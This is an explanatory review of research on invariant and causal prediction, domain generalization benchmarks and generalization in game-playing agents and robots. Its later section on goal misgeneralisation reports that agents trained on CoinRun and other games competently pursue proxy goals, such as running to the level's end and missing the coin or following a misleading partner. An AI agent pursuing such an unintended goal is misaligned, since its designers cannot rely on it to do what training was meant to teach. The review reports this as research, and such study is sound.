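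Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many environments IRM needs in a model of classification. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. Its invariant features average the same multiple of the label in every environment, while the multiple for its spurious features depends on the environment. The noise is Gaussian, and the network's input is a scrambled version of all the features. If the scrambling is linear and the data are unlimited, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's condition with a lower error, so IRM selects it instead.

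For example, suppose there are two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1. In environment A they average 2 and 1 times the label, and in environment B they average 1 and 2 times the label. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 times the label in both environments, so the same output layer is best for the sum in both. If the one invariant feature averages 1 times the label with the same noise, and the two labels are equally common, it classifies 84% of examples correctly, while the unstable sum classifies 98% correctly. In a new environment where the spurious features average −2 and −1 times the label, the sum classifies only 2% of examples correctly. The sum would stop looking stable in a third training environment unless the spurious features' averages there also added up to 3 times the label.

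The coloured digits meet this threshold, since they have two environments and one spurious dimension. The threshold is much harder to meet with photographs, in which lighting, background, season and camera can all vary in many ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real problems to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

Their nonlinear result is worse, because adding environments doesn't eliminate wrong solutions one by one. In the space of spurious features, the examples from each training environment form a cluster. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features inside these clusters. Outside them, it uses all the features, as pooled training would. With 100 spurious dimensions and suitably wide clusters, it differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four training examples in a million, so the penalty is almost zero. But in an environment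 far enough from the clusters, it behaves like a predictor trained on pooled data for nearly every example. If the spurious features' link to the label also reverses strongly enough there, it is wrong more than about 97% of the time.

Training environments that roughly covered every possible environment would prevent this, but then pooled training should work too. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to REx and similar methods. The nonlinear theorem proves that the bad predictor exists and that the penalty hardly affects it. It doesn't prove that ordinary training would produce that predictor, since training tends to find some solutions more easily than others.

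### A penalty that is too easy to satisfy

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that its penalty is a looser test than IRM's original condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1 can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's motivating examples. It can then do worse in new environments than pooled training.

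The penalty detects only errors that rescaling all the predictions together would reduce. Suppose a predictor outputs 1 for half the examples and 2 for the other half. In one environment, Y averages 1 and 2 in those groups, so the predictor is exactly right. In another, Y averages 1.8 and 1.6, so the relation has reversed. The predictions are now 0.8 too low in the first group and 0.4 too high in the second. The derivative weights these errors by the outputs, 1 and 2, so they cancel and the penalty is zero in both environments. The predictor still fails the original condition, because a free output layer could replace its outputs with 1.8 and 1.6 in the second environment.

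Arjovsky and colleagues noted that a linear test might pass predictors that are not invariant, and they left open whether the error term would always discard them. Kamath and colleagues give examples where it does not. They also find that IRM is very fragile when it has to estimate the relations from limited samples.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) calls IRM's dependence on an unrestricted output layer its "fundamental design flaw" and proposes a different principle, a "reciprocal twin" of IRM. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that with too little data per environment, IRMv1's penalty can approach zero without an invariant predictor, even when there are more environments than spurious features, and it proposes another way to train for the same goal. Small samples also cause problems for a strict test of invariance, because a stable feature will look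 slightly different in each environment by chance. Many later methods still build on the IRMv1 penalty, as *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) notes. A better penalty can close the gap between IRMv1 and IRM, but training still needs the environments that Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem requires.

### The right invariance depends on the graph

Even a method that enforced its condition perfectly might enforce the wrong one. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, consider a latent factor that affects the input but not the target, such as the clinic lighting in photographs of patients' retinas. A hidden common cause, whose distribution changes between environments, links this factor to the target. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal graph fit this description and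 that each implies a different invariance for features the latent factor doesn't affect.

| Structure | Example | What stays the same across environments |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the target causes the features | Eye disease from a photo of the retina | The features, among examples with the same label |
| Confounded descendant: the features include causes and effects of the target | Disease from a large set of medical tests | The target, given the features |
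| Confounded outcome: the features affect a target that shares a hidden cause with the spurious factor | Whether readers find a product review helpful | The overall distribution of the features |

IRM suits the confounded-descendant structure, but in the anti-causal case it can reject a good feature. Suppose damaged blood vessels appear in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at every clinic. Among patients with damaged vessels, 90% have the disease at a clinic where half of all patients are sick, but only 50% have it at a clinic where a tenth are. The best prediction for a patient with damaged vessels therefore differs between clinics, even though the disease damages vessels in the same way at each one.

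Wang and Veitch fix this by reweighting the examples so that every environment has the same proportion of each label before applying IRM. They say that IRM researchers routinely do this, often without documenting it, and that it is critical even in the original paper's toy example. For anti-causal problems, a predictor built on the right features should then do well in a new environment unless the label proportions change a lot. This isn't assured for confounded outcomes, because the relation between features and target may itself differ between environments.

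For all three structures, if a developer could alter each training image in every way that the spurious factor might, ordinary training on the altered images would usually be enough. Brightening and darkening retinal photographs does this in part. The method requires knowing which changes are harmless. Changing a bird's colour, for instance, may turn the image into one of a different species.

### Inferring the structure

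Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method, SaCRL, that aims to work without knowing the graph. It measures how badly a representation violates each of the three invariances and mainly penalises the smallest violation. The idea is that a network can satisfy the right invariance and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one. The method needs environments that differ in enough ways to tell the three invariances apart.

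On synthetic data with 5,000 records, SaCRL picked the correct structure at least 95% of the time. On five problems built from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs.

Their results on coloured digits are less encouraging. With 5,000 images per training environment, SaCRL reached 45.2% in the test environment, compared with 27.2% for pooled training and 21.3% for IRM. All three did worse than guessing, and IRM was far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, so the details of training matter at least as much as the choice of method. Behnam and Wang say IRM did poorly because it enforces the wrong invariance. That seems unlikely, because the mix of digits is the same in every environment, so digit shape satisfies both IRM's invariance and the anti-causal one. A baseline designed for the anti-causal invariance scored even lower, at 10.3%.

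On three collections of natural images and drawings, SaCRL beat pooled training by about 2 to 4 percentage points when both used a fixed pre-trained network. But Behnam and Wang chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on the test environments, which a real user could not do. In one test where they fine-tuned the whole network, SaCRL scored 95.0% and pooled training 95.1%. On the one collection where they examined the selected structures, the selection depended on which environment they held out, and the data were inconsistent with all three invariances every time.

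### When the environment changes the target

If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, the same X-ray can have a different correct label in each. No representation of the X-ray can then have the same relation to the label everywhere. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, therefore model the environment's effect instead of trying to remove it. Their prediction for environment e starts from

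βᵀf(x) + γₑ, with γₑ drawn from N(0, σ²)

where f is a neural network, β holds the weights of its output layer, and γₑ is a *random intercept* that shifts every prediction in that environment up or down. Training estimates the shared part and how much the intercepts vary. For a new hospital, whose intercept is unknown, the model averages over the possible values.

This changes the goal from minimizing worst-case error to minimizing average error over environments like those in training. It also keeps features that help on average, even if IRM would discard them. An intercept can represent a change from Y ← X₁ + U to Y ← X₁ + 3 + U, but not a change to Y ← 2X₁ + U, where the environment changes the strength of an effect. Slavutsky and Blei simulated both kinds of change. For pure shifts, their model's error was close to the best possible. When the strength changed too, its error was further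 from the best possible but still lower than that of pooled training, IRM and V-REx.

They also made new versions of the coloured digits, including one in which colour directly affects the label by an amount that varies between environments. Their model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment, even where the effect of colour reversed. It also had the highest accuracy on tumour images from hospitals not used in training.

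In another test, the models predicted whether molecules would be active in four laboratory assays, with molecules grouped into environments by their core structure. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. CLoVE trains models to give predicted probabilities that are equally reliable in every environment.

| Assay | Pooled | IRM | V-REx | CLoVE | Random intercept |
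|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0 (18.8) | 86.2 (7.0) | 80.6 (16.3) | 88.4 (3.1) | 90.8 (0.7) |
| 686979 | 79.0 (3.6) | 72.1 (15.1) | 72.1 (15.8) | 73.2 (9.2) | 82.8 (0.0) |
| 504332 | 64.9 (25.2) | 65.3 (18.6) | 66.3 (23.1) | 72.8 (21.9) | 86.6 (0.0) |
| 686978 | 65.4 (20.4) | 72.7 (3.0) | 69.3 (7.9) | 72.5 (4.5) | 77.1 (0.2) |

The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy on all four assays and varied least between runs. But on two assays its accuracy was identical across runs to three decimal places, which would also happen if it gave every molecule the same answer. If 82.8% of the test molecules in assay 686979 were inactive, predicting an 82.8% chance of inactivity for every molecule would give a log loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) of about 0.46, slightly better than the model's 0.51. Comparing the model with this constant prediction would show whether it had learned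 anything about those molecules.

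## Do invariant or causal predictors do better on real data?

Invariant and causal predictors do not do better on most of the real datasets where researchers have tested them. Methods such as IRM and REx rarely beat pooled training by a clear margin, and models that use only known causes usually do worse than models that use every recorded feature. The implications for the theory are less clear, because many of these datasets may lack the kind of change that causal predictors protect against.

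### Nine methods under the same conditions

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for predicting in new environments, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing training settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced DomainBed, which runs every method under the same conditions. Its first release covered pooled training and eight other methods on seven image datasets, including the coloured digits and the camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues.

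For each collection, they held out one environment at a time and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average percentage accuracy in the held-out environments for five of the nine methods. Mixup trains on blends of examples from two environments, and CORAL makes the means and covariances of the network's features match across environments. DomainNet is a large collection of photographs, sketches and other pictures.

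| Method | Coloured digits | Camera traps | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 52.0 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |
| Mixup | 51.9 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |

No method beat pooled training by more than one percentage point on average. IRM averaged less than pooled training almost entirely because of its results on DomainNet. On the other six collections, IRM averaged 71.1% and pooled training 71.3%.

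Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of pooled training also beat the best published results they compared it with on four collections, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on pictures of household and office objects. They suspect that a larger network, random alterations of the training pictures and careful tuning explain this. Their result means that some of the progress reported before 2020 came from comparisons with a weak baseline. It does not refute earlier work because, as they note, other methods might also improve with the same advantages.

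### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings that developers must choose, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. In ordinary machine learning, they try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Here, the predictor has to work in an environment nobody has seen yet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing settings, and the results on the coloured digits show how much the choice of rule matters. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, with each of the three environments used once as the test.

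| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment in turn, after training on the others | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM clearly does better only under the last rule, which nobody could use in practice. When colour is the better predictor in both training environments, a network that relies on colour scores well on new examples from those environments. The first rule therefore favours settings that make IRM's penalty ineffective. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings.

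One possible answer is to choose models by invariance instead of accuracy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that selecting models by tests of conditional independence gave better results than selecting them by validation accuracy. It also reports that its causal method was competitive with others on average but beat all of them in the worst environment. Stable predictors should have an advantage in the worst environment, and DomainBed's averages could hide that advantage.

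Later comparisons found results similar to the first. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that most methods do about as well as pooled training on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, although it reports gains for its own method on almost every dataset. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) notes that methods which do well on some kinds of shift fail on others, and that accuracy falls further when several attributes shift at once. Using larger pre-trained networks has not clearly changed these results, and Behnam and Wang's method had no advantage over pooled training in the test where they fine-tuned a whole network.

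### Choosing the causes by hand

If a method fails on photographs, it may have failed to find the causes, or the causes may not have improved its predictions. These two explanations are easier to tell apart with tables of data about people, because every column has a meaning and researchers can use medical and social research to identify which columns are likely causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

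They sorted each task's features into overlapping groups. A feature is *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The *arguably causal* group contains the causal features and any others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. A feature is *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue the reverse.

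One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the environments. Of the 25 features, Nastl and Hardt labelled four as causal: education, sex, marital status and having ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They labelled another 13, including body weight, diet and exercise, as arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. Six are anti-causal, including high blood pressure and health insurance. Another task is to predict whether an employed adult in a new region of the United States earns more than $56,000. For that task, they labelled only age, sex, race and place of birth as causal.

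For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model and tuned them on data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training environments, within the margin of error. Models with arguably causal features came next, then models with causal features. The causal models' accuracy fell no less in new environments, except in one task where the causal model gave every patient the more common answer. In seven tasks, it fell significantly more.

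Causal models often predicted the more common answer in other tasks too, and in seven of the 16 they did little else. This makes the strict causal group a weak basis for comparison. For example, four facts about a person do not predict income well anywhere. The arguably causal group is a fairer test, and the gap is much smaller for that group.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) used Nastl and Hardt's groups on several of the same datasets. The table gives the average accuracy in new environments, in per cent. XGBoost is a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

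| Model | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, pooled | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network, pooled | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Moving from causal to arguably causal features raises XGBoost's score by almost 7 points, and adding all the other features raises it by another 0.3. Three of the other models do slightly worse with all the features. The low scores of IRM and V-REx call for some caution, because Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random choices of settings instead of tuning each method. Another comparison, in their 2026 conference slides, gives different scores but the same order: 80.9% for the neural network, 79.6% for Group DRO and 65.5% for IRM.

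### Effects, and algorithms that look for causes

Nastl and Hardt's results for anti-causal features are more surprising. In the five tasks with such features, models that used only these features did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. Yet adding the same features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks.

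They also tried methods designed to find stable relations. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM, REx and three similar methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of the six tasks where they could run it. The PC algorithm, which works from independences in the data, returned something in four of 14 tasks. For diabetes it returned high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt regard as an effect of the disease.

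The researchers may have put some features in the wrong group, so they tried removing causal features one at a time and adding others to the arguably causal group one at a time. They also drew 500 random subsets of the features for each of 14 tasks. Almost none did significantly better than the full set in a new environment. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where the environments are schools. Accuracy in new schools rose when the model was not given the skill that the question tested. That feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, but the mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools.

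Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory that a predictor built on all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error if other variables may change without limit while the target's mechanism stays fixed. They doubt that tables like these meet those conditions. They also offer a simple reason why using every variable might work. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best prediction for a given person is the same everywhere, so the best model for one environment is also the best for the others.

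### Had the "causal" features stayed stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by looking at which relations had changed. They took three tasks (income, public health coverage and voting) with especially large gaps between causal and all-feature models. They used Nastl and Hardt's appendix to find each feature's *concept shift*, which measures how much its relation to the target differs between environments. Many of the causal and arguably causal features had the largest shifts, including race and place of birth for income, while many of the other features hardly shifted.

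This largely explains the result, since a model gains nothing by keeping unstable features and dropping stable ones. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either some features were in the wrong group or hidden variables affected the target. The second explanation seems likely for place of birth, whose link to income must depend on migration, schooling and local labour markets. But a true cause's relation to the target can also shift without any error or hidden variable. In the earlier example Y ← X₁ + 2W + U, the relation between X₁ and Y moves up or down whenever W becomes more or less common, whether or not the analyst recorded W.

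Machlanski and colleagues also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking that the causal features were stable before using them. This objection is weaker because someone predicting in a new region cannot check stability there in advance. Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal knowledge is a good substitute for that check, and on these tasks it was not.

To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues simulated

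y = ax + s·bᵀr + N(0, 1)

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and a and b are fixed weights. In training, s = 1. Suppose that bᵀr has variance 1 and is independent of x. A model with all the features then has a mean squared error of 1, and a model with x alone has an error of 2. If s changes to −1 in the test, the error of the first model rises to 1 + 2² = 5, while that of the second stays at 2. The causal model loses when nothing changes and wins when the other relation reverses.

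The simulation shows that a model benefits from dropping features whose relation to the target will reverse. This finding is less about causes than it appears to be. The equation computes y from r, so r is also a cause of y, and switching s from 1 to −1 changes how y is generated. The result would be the same if x were an effect of y.

Nastl and Hardt's own simulations come closer to the disputed claim. They shifted the target, its causes, its effects or the hidden common causes by increasing amounts. Using all the features was best unless only the target's effects shifted, and shifted strongly. So the two groups agree more than their titles suggest. Neither has yet produced a real dataset on which the causal model predicts better, although Nastl and Hardt name two candidates from earlier research: deaths from pneumonia, and hospital deaths before and after a change of computer system.

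### Extra features as stand-ins for hidden causes

Reddy and colleagues explain both results by hidden common causes whose distribution differs between environments. Suppose that U is hidden and that

X ← U + N(0, 1)
Y ← X − 2U + noise

with U = 0 throughout environment A and U = 10 throughout B. Within each environment, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But X averages 0 in A and 10 in B, while Y averages 0 in A and −10 in B, so pooled training finds a slope of −0.92. Reddy and colleagues found in a simulation of this kind that IRM, V-REx and Group DRO also learned the wrong direction.

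A predictor with the wrong causal slope can still predict well. In a new environment where U = 20, X averages 20 and Y averages −20. The pooled predictor gives about −19, while a predictor with the correct causal slope of 1, and the intercept that best fits the training data, gives 10. If someone instead set X to 20 while U stayed at 0, Y would average 20, and the pooled predictor would have the much larger error. The causal slope is useful for predicting the effects of interventions, which most benchmarks don't test.

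A feature that reveals U removes the conflict. In this example, the average of X in each environment equals U, so a model that receives both X and that average can learn Y = X − 2 × average and predict correctly in the new environment too. Other features can also provide information about unobserved conditions. Nastl and Hardt found that removing the survey year or a person's home state from some tasks lowered accuracy in new environments. They suggest that these features carry information about the state of the economy or people's social circumstances.

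Reddy and colleagues introduced a *sign consistency* measure to test their explanation on real data. They move from a smaller group of features to a larger one and record whether accuracy improves and whether a second quantity moves in the direction their theory counts as helpful. Sign consistency is the fraction of cases in which both happen or neither does. For concept shift, which should fall, it is between 0.89 and 0.94 for all five models. For the information that the features carry about the target within an environment, which should rise, it is 0.89 for XGBoost and between 0.64 and 0.78 for the others.

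The figures for concept shift rest on doubtful estimates. Reddy and colleagues measure it as the information that the environment adds about the target once the features are known, and they report values of about 2 for seven of their eight datasets. The targets in these datasets are yes-or-no answers, which contain at most 1 bit of information, so values of 2 are impossible. Their other estimates also imply much lower ones. The information that the environment carries about features and target together is the same in whichever order one counts it:

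I(X; E | Y) + I(Y; E) = I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X)

For income, the first three terms are 0.168, 0.075 and 0.147, which leaves 0.096 for concept shift. The paper reports 2.059.

Hidden common causes are still a plausible explanation, and the simulated example shows that they can produce the pattern, but the real data do not yet show that they are the main reason for it. Reddy and colleagues also argue that models should learn a separate relation for each environment, but XGBoost, the best model in their comparison, was trained on data pooled across environments.

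### Tests in which nothing reverses

A 2021 paper by Miller and others described a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Plotting many models' accuracy in a new environment against their accuracy on familiar data often gives points close to a straight line, once both axes are suitably rescaled. When this happens, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate in the new environment, and the best way to improve accuracy there is to improve the model in general.

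The running example, in which g links Y to its effect X₂, shows when to expect this. The table compares three predictors of the form (1 − w)X₁ + wX₂ by mean squared error.

| Weight w on the effect X₂ | Training, g = 1 | New environment, g = 1.5 | New environment, g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 3.50 |

The predictors rank in the same order at g = 1.5 as in training, and in the opposite order at g = −1. At g = 1.5, relying on the spurious feature still improves predictions even though the environment has changed, so a researcher who tested only there would conclude that causal predictors are worse.

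In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) ask when such a test can show whether a model has learned causes. One condition they give is that the non-causal correlations reverse between training and test. In later work, Salaudeen and others argue that "accuracy on the line", where models that are more accurate in training are also more accurate in the new environment, is itself a warning sign. If using a spurious feature did harm in the new environment, the models that exploit it best in training should do worse there. Many popular benchmarks show accuracy on the line, so they cannot test whether a model has learned causes.

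Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noticed something similar about their own collections in DomainBed. Apart from the coloured digits, the environments change how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. They asked why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when a developer who needed that could label a few cartoons.

The argument about misspecified benchmarks has merit, but it also limits what supporters of causal methods can claim. A reversal as strong as the one in the coloured digits may be rare in practice, and the running example showed that a feature can remain useful when its relation to the target merely weakens. If most real shifts are mild, the benchmarks are a poor test of the theory but still a fair guide to what a hospital or a bank should use under ordinary conditions. Average accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't help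 a developer who fears a rare, severe shift.

### Changing the data instead of the method

The largest gains in image recognition came from CLIP, a network that was not designed to find invariant or causal predictors. OpenAI released it in 2021, having trained it to match pictures from the web with their captions. It recognised sketches and unusual photographs far better than earlier networks with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. CLIP differed from those networks in several ways, including its captions, its training objective and the number and variety of its pictures. In a 2022 paper, Fang and others separated these factors and found that the variety of the training pictures accounted for most of the gain, while the captions and the objective contributed little.

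That finding could mean that varied pictures teach a network which features are stable, or simply that they include pictures like those in the test. To check, Mayilvahanan and others removed the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures and trained again. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies were only part of the explanation. In a later study, they filtered out drawings and other renditions and trained similar networks on natural photographs alone, and those networks did much worse on renditions. A good part of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new environments therefore came from having seen those environments in training.

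Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, give a theoretical reason to expect varied training data to help beyond improving coverage. They prove bounds showing that a larger shift among the training data brings the learned model closer to an invariant predictor. Under certain conditions on the data, pooled training does about as well as a predictor that is invariant by design.

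Training data can be made more varied without adding records. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies networks that learn from many prediction tasks and then make predictions on a new table after seeing some of its rows. A single table can supply many tasks, because any column can be the target and any selection of the others can be the features. Ten columns give 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 tasks. The researchers kept the rows and columns the same and varied only the number of tasks. Networks trained on five tasks did barely better than chance on tables from other fields, but those trained on tens of thousands did well. They did well with every training table the researchers tried, although some tables were clearly better than others.

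The number of different relations mattered more in that experiment than the amount of data. But if a factor never varies in a table, no number of tasks from that table can reveal its effect.

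## What does varied training do to game-playing agents and robots?

A program can generate as many game levels as researchers want, whereas they cannot create new hospitals to test a prediction method. In games and simulators, they can therefore choose how many environments an agent trains on and how those environments differ, then measure the effect of each choice. Researchers have less control with real robots, but two groups have varied the number of places a robot's training data comes from while keeping the amount of data the same.

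### Training on more levels

In the 2010s, researchers commonly tested a game-playing agent on the same levels it had trained on. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) objected in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that such tests reveal little about how an agent copes with anything new. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and earns its only reward by collecting a single coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on any number of them and test on others.

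The agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, except for one that had an unlimited supply and encountered about 2 million. Every agent played for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with two kinds of network.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
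|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks solved almost every training level but only two-thirds of the new ones. At 4,000 levels, the gap between training and new levels was under 2 points for the deeper network and still about 12 for the shallower one. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the network, and it also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, agents solved 87.5% of new mazes after training on 16,000 and 97.7% after training on 64,000.

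Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. The games generate levels that vary in layout, artwork, and where and when objects appear. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

In another experiment, the researchers presented the levels in a fixed order. Each attempt began at the first level, and the agent had to clear each level to reach the next, so it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers then chose levels at random, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The older Atari benchmark used roughly the same fixed-order training.

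### A coin that never moved

In these tests, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, and CoinRun's generator always put the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that ran right and ignored the coin would score as well as one that looked for it. Because the coin's position was constant, like W in the earlier example, even 2 million levels contained no information about what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

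In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels of this kind and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually without collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

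They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger percentages reduced it further.

Such a small share was enough because going to the coin earns the reward in every CoinRun level, whereas running right fails in some of them. Maximising the average reward therefore favours the intended goal as soon as the coin moves at all, and training needs no special penalty for unstable features. Pooled training on the coloured digits, by contrast, relied on colour despite many more exceptions, because colour predicted those labels better than shape did.

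An agent may still learn the wrong goal first and keep it. Langosco and colleagues saw this in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in new mazes even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region of that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

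One possible reason is that going to the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese when the region is small. A randomly placed coin, though, may be far from the end of the level, so an agent that goes right can miss it. If this is correct, a few large changes may teach more than many small ones. But the two experiments used different games, so they don't test this directly.

The CoinRun agents also show that describing an agent as having a single goal can be too simple. These agents have two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes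 for the coin. The coin still had some influence on the agents, since they missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

### Other things that stayed the same

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in two other maze games, even though each maze was new. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples. In one, an agent earns points for apples, loses points when monsters hit it, and can pick up shields. In another, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode, and it can learn the order by watching a partner.

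| Game | The same throughout training | Changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the yellow line | The target was both yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Apples and monsters | Monsters almost always present | No monsters for much of the episode | Collected too many shields and too few apples |
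| Follow the partner | The partner knew the right order | The partner used a wrong order | Followed the partner despite losing points |

In the monster game, training episodes lasted 25 steps, which was usually too short for the agent to destroy all the monsters, while test episodes lasted 200. More 25-step episodes would mostly have repeated the same situation. When Shah and colleagues lengthened the training episodes to 100 steps, the agent met periods without monsters and then behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

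The sphere game shows that an agent can experience a lot of variety in training without meeting the kind it needs. The order changed from episode to episode, and the agent could see its own rewards, so it had the information to notice that its partner was wrong. But during training, following the partner had always worked. Shah and colleagues add that their definition of goal misgeneralisation concerns only behaviour and doesn't require the network to represent a goal.

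Other players are part of an agent's environment and can also vary. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained agents in four multiplayer games, which involved harvesting apples, steering through traffic, cooking soup and capturing flags. They varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000 and, separately, the number of different agents that learned together. Training on more levels improved results on new levels in all four games. Larger groups of agents tended to behave in more varied ways, but this variety improved results in only some of the games.

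### Varying the physics

A robot simulator's values for friction, weight and size never quite match those of the real robot, and a network trained with a single set of values may depend on those values. *Domain randomisation* draws new values for each simulated episode, so the real robot's values become one more variation for the network.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a network in varied simulations to control a five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the network moved the fingers. By the end of training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

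The network never received these values, which were latent variables that stayed constant within an episode and differed between episodes. But it had a memory, an internal state that carries information from one moment to the next, so it could use the cube's movement early in an episode to adjust how the hand handled it later.

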